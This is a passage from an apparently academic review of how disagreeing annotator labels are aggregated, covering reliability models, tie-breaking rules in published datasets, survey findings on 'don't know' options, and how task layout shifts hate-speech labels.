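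Ivey and colleagues' model gives each group a separate true label and treats only departures from the group's label as errors. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their actual reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used model that assumes one true label for everyone. However, someone must decide beforehand which groups matter. Because the model also assumes a single view within each group, it would rate a privacy-minded member of a safety-minded group as unreliable.

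Some projects remove low-scoring annotators altogether. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested this on two datasets in which quality checks had already identified the spammers, people who answer without properly doing the task. Spammers made up 19 of 123 annotators in a dataset on harmful language and 40 of 207 in a survey of crowdworkers' opinions about their work. Fleisig and colleagues ranked everyone by MACE and two other reliability scores and removed the lowest-ranked.

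Removing less than 5 per cent of annotators was safest. Removing more moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators. On the crowdworker survey, assuming that everyone was genuine classified people at least as accurately as removing any number of annotators. Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always clicks the most popular answer agrees with other people fairly often, and so can score better than a sincere dissenter.

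A project can also avoid collecting dissenting labels in the first place. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) predicted which annotators' responses were likely to disagree with the majority on two image datasets, so that the project need not pay for them. They cut over 35 per cent of the repeated labels and kept more than 99.9 per cent of the majority labels. This saving is sensible if the minority votes are mistakes, but on the privacy items it would come from not asking the two people who disagree.

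Dissent is a mistake more often in some tasks than in others. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, sampled 100 disputed posts from each of two datasets on sexism. An expert judged that the minority's label had a reasonable justification in 69 per cent of the disagreements in one dataset and 76 per cent in the other. In the second dataset, most of these justified disagreements arose because several labels fitted the same post and each annotator could choose only one, so not all of them were differences of values.

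### Reliability models applied to moral data

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, applied a version of Dawid and Skene's model to about 250,000 human labels on tweets, news passages and Reddit comments. The labels record whether a text expresses values such as care, fairness or loyalty, not whether anyone in it acted wrongly. The task is therefore closer to reading comprehension than to moral judgement, although people can still disagree about how explicit an appeal to fairness must be to count.

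Skorski and Landowska added three language models to the human annotators, one at a time, and compared the estimated error rates. On average, the humans missed 52.7 per cent of the moral content, compared with 19.4 per cent for the language models. The language models had a higher false alarm rate, at 16.1 per cent compared with 10.1 per cent for the humans. They conclude that humans systematically fail to detect genuine moral signals.

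This conclusion depends on the hidden labels being correct. In these figures, "missing" moral content means disagreeing with a label that the statistical model inferred from the votes, so a careful reader with a high threshold for moral content can look the same as an inattentive one. The language model being tested also helped determine those labels. The news collection has only about 1.3 human labels per passage, so the language model's vote may have strongly influenced what counted as true there.

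An independent expert sided with the language models on most of a selection of posts where the models had found much more moral content than the humans. One of the paper's examples is a post asking whether Emmanuel Macron should dispose of "the Algerian dictator". No human annotator marked any moral language in it, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority. The expert's support suggests the broader reading is reasonable, but it doesn't make the narrower one a mistake. Skorski and Landowska's method could have allowed for differences between demographic groups, but they left those differences out because only the news collection had the necessary information.

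Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to actual moral verdicts in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*. Several language models scored 42,501 Reddit dilemmas for acceptability on a scale from 0 to 1 under five moral theories. An EM procedure combined the scores into a consensus and estimated each model's reliability. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that such dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers and say they aim for "coherence over correctness".

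Even so, they distinguish plausible alternative views from "poor performance", and they retrain parts of the most divergent models to bring those models closer to the consensus. A model's distance from the consensus doesn't show whether it is performing poorly or dissenting on principle. The weighting also favours models that give scores near 0 or 1. A model that gives a hard dilemma 0.5 may be judging it well, but it will have less influence than one that gives 0.95.

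### Two coders and a fixed budget

With only two annotators, agreement can't show which one is more reliable, because each agrees with the other equally often. Survey researchers often have two coders sort people's written answers into categories, and every disagreement between them is a tie.

He and Schonlau (2020), in *Automatic Coding of Open-ended Questions into Multiple Classes*, compared five ways to prepare such data for training a classifier:

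- Single coding: one coder labels each text, so no disagreement can appear.
- Replication: two coders label each text, and it enters the training data twice, once with each label.
- Removing differences: two coders label each text, and the project discards the texts on which they disagree.
- Majority vote: a third coder chooses between the two labels when the first two coders disagree.
- Expert decision: an expert settles each disagreement.

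The more people work on each text, the fewer texts a project can afford. If the budget pays for N labels from ordinary coders, single coding covers N texts, while replication and removal each cover N/2. The cost of majority voting and expert decision depends on D, the share of texts on which two coders disagree. A third vote costs the same as any other label, so majority voting covers N/(2 + D) texts. If an expert costs t times as much as an ordinary coder, expert decision covers N/(2 + tD).

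He and Schonlau derive D from the coders' error rates. If qᵢ is the share of texts whose true class is i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that a coder puts such a text in class j, then:

D = 1 − Σᵢ qᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ²

The squared terms give the probability that two independent coders choose the same class. If each coder has an error rate of p and errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, the formula simplifies to D = 2p − p²L/(L − 1), where L is the number of classes.

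The last two columns of the table are based on a budget of 1,000 labels, four classes, coders with a 20 per cent error rate, and an expert who costs ten times as much as a coder and never makes a mistake. Under these assumptions, the coders will disagree on 34.7 per cent of texts.

| Strategy | Texts covered | Training examples | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single coding | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
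| Replication | 500 | 1,000, two per text | 80% |
| Removing differences | 500 | about 327 | 98% |
| Majority vote | about 426 | about 426 | 94% |
| Expert decision | about 183 | about 183 | 99% |

To find out whether a classifier benefits more from many texts or from clean labels, He and Schonlau used 1,758 answers to a Dutch survey question. Respondents said what a patient called Joe should do when his doctor has told him to come back in two weeks but the next free appointment is more than a month away. Coders had sorted the answers into four classes, from proactive to destructive, and an expert had settled their disagreements.

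He and Schonlau treated the resulting codes as correct, added artificial errors to the training texts and measured how well a classifier predicted the correct codes of the remaining texts. They repeated this 100 times at each error rate. They also tried three patterns of error: spread evenly over the wrong classes, only into neighbouring classes, and only towards higher classes.

When the project already had two codes for every text, expert decision was best under all three error patterns. Removing differences came second when errors were spread evenly or fell into neighbouring classes. When coders leaned towards higher classes, majority vote came second and replication third. A likely reason is that coders then never mislabel texts from the highest class, so they never disagree about them. Removal therefore discards texts only from the other classes. In their closing discussion, He and Schonlau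 nevertheless call majority vote the usual runner-up and recommend it to researchers who have two codes for each text but no expert.

On a fixed budget, single coding worked best until the error rate reached roughly 35 to 45 per cent, depending on the pattern of errors. Above that, expert decision was better. At 40 per cent error, for example, the budget in the table would cover only about 127 texts with expert decisions, but about 95 per cent of their labels would be correct, compared with 60 per cent under single coding. He and Schonlau add that a project with so many errors should probably redesign its categories or instructions.

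They then tested the strategies on the coders' real labels, leaving out majority vote because there was no third coder. One dataset was the answers about Joe, with an estimated error rate of 12 per cent. The other was 1,445 answers from Germany about what people had considered when assessing their happiness, sorted into 34 classes, with an estimated error rate of 4 per cent.

When two codes were already available, expert decision and replication both did significantly better than single coding in both datasets. On a fixed budget, single coding was clearly best on the happiness data. According to the paper, it was also best for the answers about Joe. One sentence reports a significant advantage for expert decision on those answers, but this is probably a slip, because the next sentence describes the result as consistent with single coding being preferable below an error rate of about 40 per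 cent, and the paper's conclusion also favours single coding.

He and Schonlau's earlier paper, *Automatic Coding of Text Answers to Open-Ended Questions* (2020), studied coding with only two classes. Double coding was worth its cost once the error rate exceeded about 20 to 35 per cent. Having an expert settle disagreements was again best, and removing the answers on which coders disagreed came second, whether or not the budget was fixed. Removal works better with two classes than with four because a split between the only two options gives no information about the answer, while a split with four classes suggests that the other two are wrong.

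Other studies of fixed labelling budgets found different thresholds for when to collect repeated labels. *ActiveLab* (2023), which describes a method for choosing which examples to label next, found that relabelling was vital when more than 20 per cent of labels were wrong. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found that labelling each item once was best if annotators were good enough, but a standard EM method did better with several labels on fewer items. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice* (2023), on locating objects in images, found that repeated labels reduced performance only slightly, provided the training method could use each annotator's labels separately. The choice between more items and more votes therefore depends on the training method as well as the error rate.

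### Without a correct code

The budget formulas from He and Schonlau still work for value judgements, although the accuracy rankings are harder to transfer. The formulas need only the cost of an expert and the rate of disagreement, which a project can measure without knowing who is right.

The advantage of expert decision depends most directly on the existence of a correct label. He and Schonlau assume that the expert never makes a mistake, and they note that an expert who erred as often as an ordinary coder would do no better than a third vote. If nobody has special authority on how to weigh privacy against safety, an expert's opinion is one more vote at ten times the price. In the example above, using the expert would reduce the number of texts covered from 426 to 183 with no benefit.

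In the tests on real labels, the "correct" codes included the expert's decisions, so the classifier trained on those decisions was also scored against them. This is reasonable if the expert knows the coding manual better than anyone else. On a value question, though, a high score would show only that the classifier had learned the expert's opinions. Pandya and colleagues give a similar warning about labels that depend on a single expert.

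The 35 to 45 per cent threshold also loses its meaning. Suppose a project measures its two coders' errors against an expert who always chooses one of their labels. Each disagreement then counts as an error by exactly one coder, so their average error rate is half their disagreement rate. They would have to disagree on 70 per cent of the items to reach an average error rate of 35 per cent. The answers about Joe roughly fit this arithmetic. *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions* (He and Schonlau, 2021) reports that the two coders disagreed on 23 per cent of them and had an average error rate of about 13 per cent on the test texts.

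A project that applied the threshold to value judgements would therefore almost always choose single coding, which cannot show which items divide people. *On the Automatic Coding of Text Answers to Open-ended Questions in Surveys*, a thesis by He, proposes a compromise in which coders double-code a sample of answers, use it to predict which other answers are likely to contain errors, and add a second code only to those. This would reveal at least some of the disagreements, though it was designed to find mistakes.

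Removing items on which coders disagree and adding a third vote both work well on factual items because independent coders rarely make the same mistake. In the four-class example, removal raises the share of correct labels from 80 to 98 per cent, and a third vote raises it to 94 per cent. But if 55 per cent of people find an act acceptable and 45 per cent do not, two people picked at random will agree about half the time, and in 40 per cent of those cases they will both hold the minority view. Removal discards the items on which they disagree and keeps the rest as if they were settled. A third vote does little better, lowering the chance that the label is the minority view from 45 per cent with one person to about 43 per cent.

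Replication did poorly in most of the simulations because at least one of the two labels on every disputed text had to be wrong. Two sincere judgements on a value question can differ without either being wrong, and replication is the only one of the five strategies that keeps both labels.

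## What published datasets do with unresolved items

He and Schonlau defined their five strategies in advance, which made them easy to compare. But readers of published datasets often have to guess which strategy was used.

### How often papers report the method

Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text datasets and noted how each project had managed label quality. In 298 of them, people had written or labelled some of the material, and roughly 200 of those projects had to combine several labels into one. Of these, 34 per cent reported majority voting, 14 per cent had skilled annotators settle the labels by hand, and 1 per cent used a probabilistic model such as Dawid and Skene's. Another 46 per cent either described their method unclearly or did not report it.

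Only 8 per cent reported that further workers or experts broke ties after a majority vote. If that is a share of the same 200 papers, about three quarters of those that named majority voting did not mention consulting anyone to break ties. Some of these projects may have had no ties, and others may have dropped the tied items, since 29 papers described filtering on agreement. Klie and colleagues count a plurality as majority voting, so the 34 per cent figure for majority voting doesn't show how many projects would have accepted a 2-1-1 vote.

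Klie and colleagues regard their own figures as optimistic. They took their papers from Papers With Code, a volunteer-run catalogue, as it stood in November 2022, and all of the papers had passed peer review at major venues for language technology. When they checked a random sample of 500 papers from the same venues, the catalogue contained only 27 per cent of the datasets mentioned and leaned slightly towards popular ones. They could also count only what a paper reported, so a project with an unreported but sensible tie rule looks the same as a project with none. One person did all the reading, in over 100 hours and several passes, so nobody can tell how often a second reader would have classified a paper differently.

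### The rules of seven datasets

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented SNLI, a dataset in which annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two of the other datasets separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) used tweets, and *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) used posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network.

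Two more datasets record which moral concerns a text expresses, such as care, loyalty or authority. One is the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes and reanalyses. The other is its Reddit counterpart, which Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) built from comments and present in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*. The dataset closest to the question about the teenager's messages is *SCRUPLES*, for which Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) collected personal stories from a Reddit forum whose users vote on who was in the wrong. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) asked paid workers whether videos were authentic or manipulated. That question has a correct answer, but the study is relevant here because it is unusually explicit about ties.

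| Dataset | Votes per item | Labels offered | Winning rule | Unresolved items | Individual votes released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues: sentence pairs | 5 on a tenth of the pairs, 1 on the rest | 3 | at least 3 of 5 | marked "-" and left out of training and testing | yes |
| Davidson and colleagues: tweets | 3 or more | 3 | majority | no label | not stated in the paper |
| Mathew and colleagues: Twitter and Gab posts | 3 | 3 | at least 2 of 3 | counted as "undecided" and left out of the analysis | yes |
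| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | 3 to 8 | 10 moral categories and "non-moral" | varies with the later user | varies with the later user | yes |
| Trager and colleagues: Reddit comments | 3 to 5 | 8 categories, including 6 moral foundations | at least half | a 2-2 split counts as present | yes, with annotator profiles on request |
| Lourie and colleagues: personal stories | median of 8 | 5, including "more info" | most votes | tally kept; no tie rule in the definition of the label | totals for each label |
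| Soprano and colleagues: videos | 10 | authentic or manipulated, then the type | most votes | a 5-5 split counts as authentic | yes |

Several of these papers use the word "majority", but they define it differently. Bowman and colleagues mean more than half of the votes, Trager and colleagues mean at least half, and Soprano and colleagues mean the most votes. Davidson and colleagues left a tweet unlabelled when it had "no majority class". With three votes on three labels, that means all three votes differed. But *HateCheck* (2020), which reuses the data, reports that 8 per cent of the tweets had four to nine workers each, and it is unclear whether a 2-1-1 vote on one of those tweets produced a label.

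In SNLI, about 2 per cent of the pairs with five votes, or roughly 1,100 pairs, received no gold label. A gold label requires three votes, and with three labels to choose from, only a 2-2-1 split falls short, so all of these pairs are ties. The rate is low partly because Bowman and colleagues designed the task to prevent such splits. In their example, one sentence reports that a boat sank in the Pacific and another that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same event. To settle such questions beforehand, the researchers took the first sentence from an existing photo caption and had workers write the second about the same photograph. A project could reduce disagreement about the teenager's messages in the same way, by telling annotators to assume that the parent has no grounds for fear, but its labels would then answer a narrower question.

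The 2 per cent figure also covers only the tenth of SNLI that Bowman and colleagues checked. The other 513,000 pairs carry the label their author intended. On the checked pairs, the vote replaced the author's label in 6.8 per cent of cases and left no label in another 2.0 per cent. If the unchecked pairs are similar, a panel of five would have changed or withheld the label on about 45,000 of them.

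Later users of a dataset tend to leave out the items its makers set aside. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced MultiNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI that uses the same "-" mark for unresolved items, and advised against using them in standard evaluations. *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested large language models on both datasets and also left these items out. The items are still in the files for anyone who wants them.

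In the hate-speech datasets, an item is typically unresolved because its three annotators chose three different labels. Davidson and colleagues gave such tweets no label, and Mathew and colleagues excluded such posts from their analysis. *SafeTutors*, a test of AI tutoring systems, sends items with the same three-way split to a senior researcher, who decides the label. Of these three treatments, only the last produces an item that looks ordinary to someone training a model on it.

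Lourie and colleagues published 626,714 judgements about who was in the wrong in 32,766 stories, with a tally of votes for each story. Each story also has a single label, the one with the most votes. The median number of votes per story is eight, so 4-4 splits are possible, and the definition of the label doesn't cover them. This omission does little harm, because anyone using the data can see a tie in the tally. Voters can also say that they need to know more, and "More info" becomes the story's label if it gets the most votes.

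Some newer datasets on moral language collect information about the annotators as well as their votes. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, had five annotators, all graduate students, who resolved ambiguities in continuing discussion with the researchers. They also reported their politics and religion and completed a questionnaire on their moral values. Such a questionnaire can reveal differences that age and gender do not. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), on the "cancelling" of people for their conduct, found no statistically significant relationship between its annotators' moral profiles and their gender, age or connection to the issue. A project that replaced individual votes with averages by gender or age group could therefore lose the differences in values it was meant to preserve.

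### A default label is a policy

Trager and colleagues' rule that half the votes are enough looks like a detail of counting. It applies to each moral category separately, so if two of four annotators find an appeal to loyalty in a comment and two don't, the comment counts as expressing loyalty. Suppose each annotator independently has a 20 per cent chance of finding loyalty in a comment. The chance that the comment gets the label then depends heavily on the rule:

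| Rule | Three annotators | Four annotators |
|---|---|---|
| One vote is enough | 49% | 59% |
| At least half the votes | 10% | 18% |
| More than half the votes | 10% | 3% |

Under the "at least half" rule, adding a fourth annotator nearly doubles the chance of a loyalty label, even if each annotator is no more likely to see loyalty. In Trager and colleagues' breakdown by forum, four people annotated about half of the comments on US politics but only a quarter of those on everyday life. (The breakdown adds up to 17,821 comments, more than the corpus's stated 16,123, so these shares are approximate.) If each annotator had a 20 per cent chance of seeing loyalty in any comment, the label would appear on about 14 per cent of the political comments and 12 per cent of the everyday ones. A researcher could mistake that gap for a difference in how people talk about politics.

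Other work on moral language has used the two remaining rules in the table. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) takes news articles in which readers had highlighted moral content and labels a sentence if at least one reader highlighted any part of it. Skorski and Landowska contrast this practice with earlier research that required a strict majority and so, in their view, kept only the less ambiguous cases. If some readers but no majority see moral content in a sentence, it gets a label under the first rule but not under the second.

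Soprano and colleagues had ten workers judge each video and openly chose to count a 5-5 vote as "authentic" to limit false alarms. The results can be checked because the researchers knew which videos were manipulated. On the harder of their two collections, the final labels were wrong for one of 12 authentic videos and 26 of 36 manipulated ones. In most of the 26 misses, a majority of workers failed to notice the manipulation, and the tie rule pushed the labels further towards "authentic".

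Whether "authentic" is a good default for ties depends on what share of the videos are manipulated. In the harder collection, workers answered "manipulated" in 45 per cent of judgements on manipulated videos and 22.5 per cent of those on authentic ones. If each worker had those chances of answering "manipulated" and voted independently, about 24 per cent of manipulated videos and 4 per cent of authentic ones would tie 5-5. Actual ties would be rarer because real videos vary in difficulty. The study had three manipulated videos for every authentic one, so on these estimates about 95 per cent of its ties would be manipulated videos and the default would nearly always be wrong. On a platform where one video in a hundred is manipulated, about 94 per cent of ties would be authentic, making the default nearly always right. A team could choose a default by combining such figures with a judgement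 of how harmful each kind of error would be.

Nothing comparable is possible for the teenager's messages, since nobody can look up what proportion of such cases are truly unacceptable. The default then depends only on which outcome the project prefers, and it affects many items. Suppose four annotators judge each of 1,000 cases on which opinion is evenly divided. About 375 will tie 2-2, and each label will win about 312 outright. The share of training labels that are "unacceptable" will be about 69 per cent if ties go to "unacceptable" and 31 per cent if they go to "acceptable". Drawing lots would keep the share near 50 per cent but would make each tied label arbitrary.

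A team can also adopt a default without thinking of it as a choice. When workers in the deepfake study disagreed about the type of manipulation, ties went to the label with the smallest value, so the outcome depended on how the categories were numbered. Kohli's answer key had a similar but undocumented quirk. Breaking ties this way is probably harmless for three types of video manipulation. But in a dataset that codes "acceptable" as 0 and "unacceptable" as 1, the same rule would resolve every tie in favour of the parent.

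### How removal makes a subject look settled

A project can avoid assigning a default label by leaving unresolved items out, and on factual questions this can make the remaining labels more accurate. It also changes any measure of agreement between annotators. Suppose three annotators choose among three labels completely at random. Any given pair will agree on a third of the items. If the project discards the items on which all three differ, each pair will agree on 43 per cent of the rest. Chance-corrected agreement, which should be zero for random votes, rises to 0.14.

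All three annotators chose different labels for 919 of HateXplain's 20,148 posts (4.6 per cent), and removing these posts makes disagreement look less common than it was. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that 48.7 per cent of the 15,383 training posts had at least one dissenting vote. The training set is four fifths, to the nearest post, of what was left after the removal, so that figure excludes the 919. If the rest of the data resemble the training set, restoring them would raise the share of disputed posts to 51 per cent and lower the chance that two annotators agree on a post from 67.5 to 64.5 per cent.

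Three percentage points is a modest distortion, but removal took out 6.0 per cent of the posts from Gab and only 2.7 per cent of those from Twitter. A stricter rule that kept only unanimous items would distort the data much more. In Davidson and colleagues' data, a majority of coders labelled 5 per cent of the tweets as hate speech, but the coders were unanimous on only 1.3 per cent. About 70 per cent of the tweets labelled "offensive" had unanimous votes. The stricter rule would make reported agreement perfect by construction and reduce hate speech from 5 per cent of the data to about 2 per cent. A classifier trained on the remaining tweets would have the fewest examples of hate speech, the category it most needed to learn.

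Removal can also discard items on which most annotators agreed. *MSciNLI* (2024), a dataset of sentence pairs from scientific papers, had three experts label 6,992 pairs, and about 3 per cent had no majority label. It then kept only the 6,153 pairs whose human label matched the one that software had assigned from linking phrases in the text. Around 600 of the 839 discarded pairs had a majority label among the experts, but it differed from the software's. Scores on the remaining pairs therefore cover only cases where the human and automatic labels matched.

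Disagreement can also disappear before the vote. Mathew and colleagues ran a pilot with 621 workers and kept the 253 they judged able to classify posts accurately. Trager and colleagues started with 27 annotators and chose five to do most of the work, partly because those five gave labels consistent with other people's. As with reliability scores, a careful person with an unusual threshold for hate or loyalty may fail such screening, and their votes then never enter the data. Trager and colleagues warned that chasing agreement can suppress real variation in moral judgement, and told their annotators not to set aside their own beliefs to match the others.

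A coding guide for *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a set of Chinese social media posts, treats low agreement as information about the text. It suggests that if trained coders can't agree that a post appeals to loyalty, the link between the post and that value may be weak, or may hold only under certain conditions. Users of the data can learn this only if the dataset keeps both the post and the coders' votes. Klie and colleagues similarly advise dataset creators in general to find out why annotators disagreed before filtering anything, and to publish the raw labels as well as the final ones.

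## What survey experiments show about who is asked and how

The rules behind published datasets apply to votes that annotators have already cast. Survey researchers have long studied how such answers come about, and find that the wording of a question, the answer options and who is asked can all change the result.

Findings from survey experiments need some adapting for labelling, because a survey measures how opinion divides, while a labelling project needs a model that can label new items. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) therefore argue in *Position* that the labels should represent the population's views across the items as a whole, but don't have to match public opinion on every item.

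Majority voting makes the public look more united than it is. Suppose 60 per cent of people would answer "unacceptable" on each of 1,000 cases. If one randomly chosen person labels each case, about 600 labels will be "unacceptable", which matches opinion. If the label is instead the majority answer of five randomly chosen people, the number rises to about 683, and with 51 people it is about 926. Larger panels are better at finding the more popular answer to each case, but their labels overstate agreement more.

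### Whether to offer "don't know"

Many survey organisations leave out a "don't know" option, largely because of Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*. They were concerned about satisficing, or settling for an easy answer instead of working out one's view. In nine experiments within three household surveys, people were more likely to choose the option if they had little education, answered secretly instead of aloud, or made little effort. They also chose it more often later in the survey. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time or less responsive to a deliberate change in the question. The researchers concluded that offering the option may hide some real opinions without improving the data.

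Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested this again online in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*. They recruited 4,810 American adults from the Prolific panel. The sample matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity but was not random. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and gave a randomly chosen half the option to answer "don't know". Both groups could skip questions.

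People who were not offered a "don't know" option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. People who were offered it chose it or skipped the question 2,868 times, which was 15 per cent of the time. That share ranged from about 6 per cent on the minimum wage to 38.5 per cent on the estate tax. A skip button is therefore a poor substitute for an explicit "don't know" option, at least in an online survey.

Average support for the policies was 67.3 per cent without a "don't know" option and 58.8 per cent with it, and three of the eight questions no longer had a majority once the option was offered. On the estate tax, most people who weren't offered the option wanted repeal, while the most common answer among those who were was "don't know". Most of the fall in support came from counting the "don't know" answers in the total. Among people who took a side, the balance moved away from an even split by only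 about one percentage point on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The largest shift was three points, on COVID vaccine mandates (p = 0.04), but one such result among eight questions is weak evidence.

The option of not taking a side made more difference among the 18 per cent of respondents who could answer at most one of five factual questions about politics. They divided almost evenly on the estate tax without the option, but when it was offered, only 39 per cent of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax, a change of ten points. The option also shifted their answers by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 on an infrastructure bill, while the best-informed respondents hardly moved on these questions. These shifts would be expected if people with no opinion guess when they have to choose, because guesses pull the result towards 50-50. But the expected shift did not appear on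 three other questions.

Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that 37 per cent of the people who would have said "don't know" answered at random when that option was not offered, and that the rest had a preference but would have used the option to save effort. The share answering at random was 73 per cent among the least informed and 4 per cent among the best informed. These estimates assume that people who would have said "don't know" to save effort had the same average preference as those who took a side when the option was offered. If that is roughly right, Krosnick and colleagues' explanation that people say "don't know" to save effort fits most such answers overall, but not those of people who know little about the subject.

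Annotators may choose "don't know" less often than survey respondents do. Eckman and colleagues cite a labelling experiment in which fewer than 3 per cent chose it and the distribution of labels did not change. However, its use also depends on the item. In *Know What Not To Know* (2023), 30 crowd workers judged whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket, and 63 per cent chose "don't know / unsure" for "quality is most important to me no matter what brand".

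Working conditions can also affect whether annotators skip an item. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes an annotator called Teju who couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a game. Colleagues or supervisors could hold low accuracy and hourly counts against her, and she was advised to skip the task. A skip from someone in her position may reflect the performance review more than the item.

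Discarding "I don't understand" answers can change whose views remain. In *D3CODE* (2024), which compares judgements of offensiveness across cultures, women chose this answer for 5 per cent of items on average and men for 3 per cent. The figure was 6 per cent in North America and Western Europe and 2 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa. These differences are small, but a project that discards the answers without recording them could not detect larger ones.

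### How a forced choice produces a winner

Suppose five annotators judge whether a parent may read a teenager's messages. One thinks it acceptable, one thinks it unacceptable, and three have no view. If the three can abstain, the vote is a 1-1 tie and the item is unresolved. If they must choose a label and they guess, one label always wins. One time in four, all three guess the same way and the vote is 4-1, which looks like strong agreement.

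Guesses can also overturn a real lead. If two annotators think reading the messages is acceptable, one thinks it is unacceptable and two have no view, "acceptable" wins two to one when annotators can abstain. If the two with no view have to guess, they will both choose "unacceptable" a quarter of the time and reverse the label.

Abstentions also make it harder for a label to win a majority of the whole panel, as opposed to a majority of the votes cast. If a share d of the panel abstains and a label receives a share s of the votes cast, the label has the support of s(1 − d) of the whole panel. To be a majority of the whole panel, it needs:

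s > 0.5 / (1 − d)

If a label must win a majority of all annotators, including those who abstain, it needs 59 per cent of the votes cast when 15 per cent abstain, the average in Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment. It needs 81 per cent when 38.5 per cent abstain, as on the estate tax. Counting only votes cast avoids this higher threshold, but then a single vote is a majority if four of five annotators abstain. It makes sense to set a minimum number of votes cast and to send items that fall short to more annotators.

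### Three answers that need separate codes

An annotator who doesn't choose "acceptable" or "unacceptable" may mean different things. "I do not know" gives no verdict, "it depends" gives a conditional one, and "both are acceptable" means that a parent may either read the messages or leave them alone.

The third answer implies that reading the messages is acceptable, so coding it as "unsure" discards a vote for "acceptable". Suppose two annotators choose "unacceptable" and the other three each give a different one of these answers. If all three answers are coded as "unsure", "unsure" wins by three votes to two. With separate codes, the first person abstains, the second votes "depends" and the third counts towards "acceptable". "Unacceptable" then has a plurality, with two of the four votes cast.

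The answers also call for different next steps. If one annotator has no view, another may have one. An item marked "it depends" may need to be split into two, one with signs of danger and one without. An answer of "both are acceptable" needs no follow-up. When annotators compare two chatbot answers, it means either would do, and forcing a choice would teach the model a preference the annotator doesn't have.

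Survey researchers have run into the same problem with middle options such as "neither agree nor disagree". In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) asked people who had chosen the midpoint what they meant. They found that the vast majority had no opinion and had used the midpoint as a "face-saving" way to say so. Moving those answers to "don't know" significantly changed the results. Even a sincere midpoint can express either indifference or ambivalence, as Höhne and Krebs (2020) note in *Mismatching middle options*. For example, it could come from someone who doesn't care about the teenager's privacy, or from someone who cares about it and is also frightened for the child.

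"Don't know" answers are also hard to interpret. Wetzelhütter (2020), in *Scale-sensitive response behavior!?*, surveyed 1,282 people online about student participation and found that those who chose "don't know" didn't necessarily hold a neutral opinion. The paper also repeats an earlier list of reasons for choosing it besides ignorance, including mixed feelings when the scale has no midpoint, failure to understand the question, and satisficing.

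One way to separate these meanings is to ask about each possibility in turn. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), annotators looked at images of digits and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. For the messages, a project could ask whether reading them would be acceptable and whether leaving them unread would be acceptable. Two "yes" answers would mean that both are acceptable. Asking which missing facts would change the verdict would identify "it depends". The extra questions take more of the annotators' time, and some people tend to say yes to every yes/no question.

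### Five versions of the same task

The layout of the task can change the labels even when the items and definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 American annotators relabel 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the task and collected three labels per tweet in each version.

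| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

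The share of "offensive" labels varied by more than seven percentage points between layouts. If a change of layout raised support for that label on one item by seven points, it would reverse a large panel's majority wherever support had been between 43 and 50 per cent. Three yes/no votes always produce a majority, so anyone who saw the results from only one layout would have had no reason to suspect that the layout had affected them.

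Kern and colleagues compared the winning labels between pairs of versions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. For a yes/no label, an alpha of 0.63 means the winner differed on at most about 19 per cent of tweets.

Some of that disagreement probably comes from the small panels. Versions B and C produced almost the same share of "offensive" labels, yet their alpha was only 0.73. Different people labelled the tweets in each version, and Kern and colleagues didn't run any version twice, so we can't tell how often two panels of three would have disagreed under the same layout. The overall shares are better evidence of a layout effect, because each rests on about 9,000 labels.

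They then trained a separate set of classifiers on each version's labels, keeping all three votes, and tested each set on labels from all five versions. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2 per cent (version A) to 80.2 (version C) for offensive language, and from 68.1 (version C) to 70.4 (version B) for hate speech. For offensive language, the predictions of classifiers trained on versions B to E agreed closely with one another, with alphas of 0.86 to 0.90, but agreed less with those of classifiers trained on version A, with alphas of 0.68 to 0.75.

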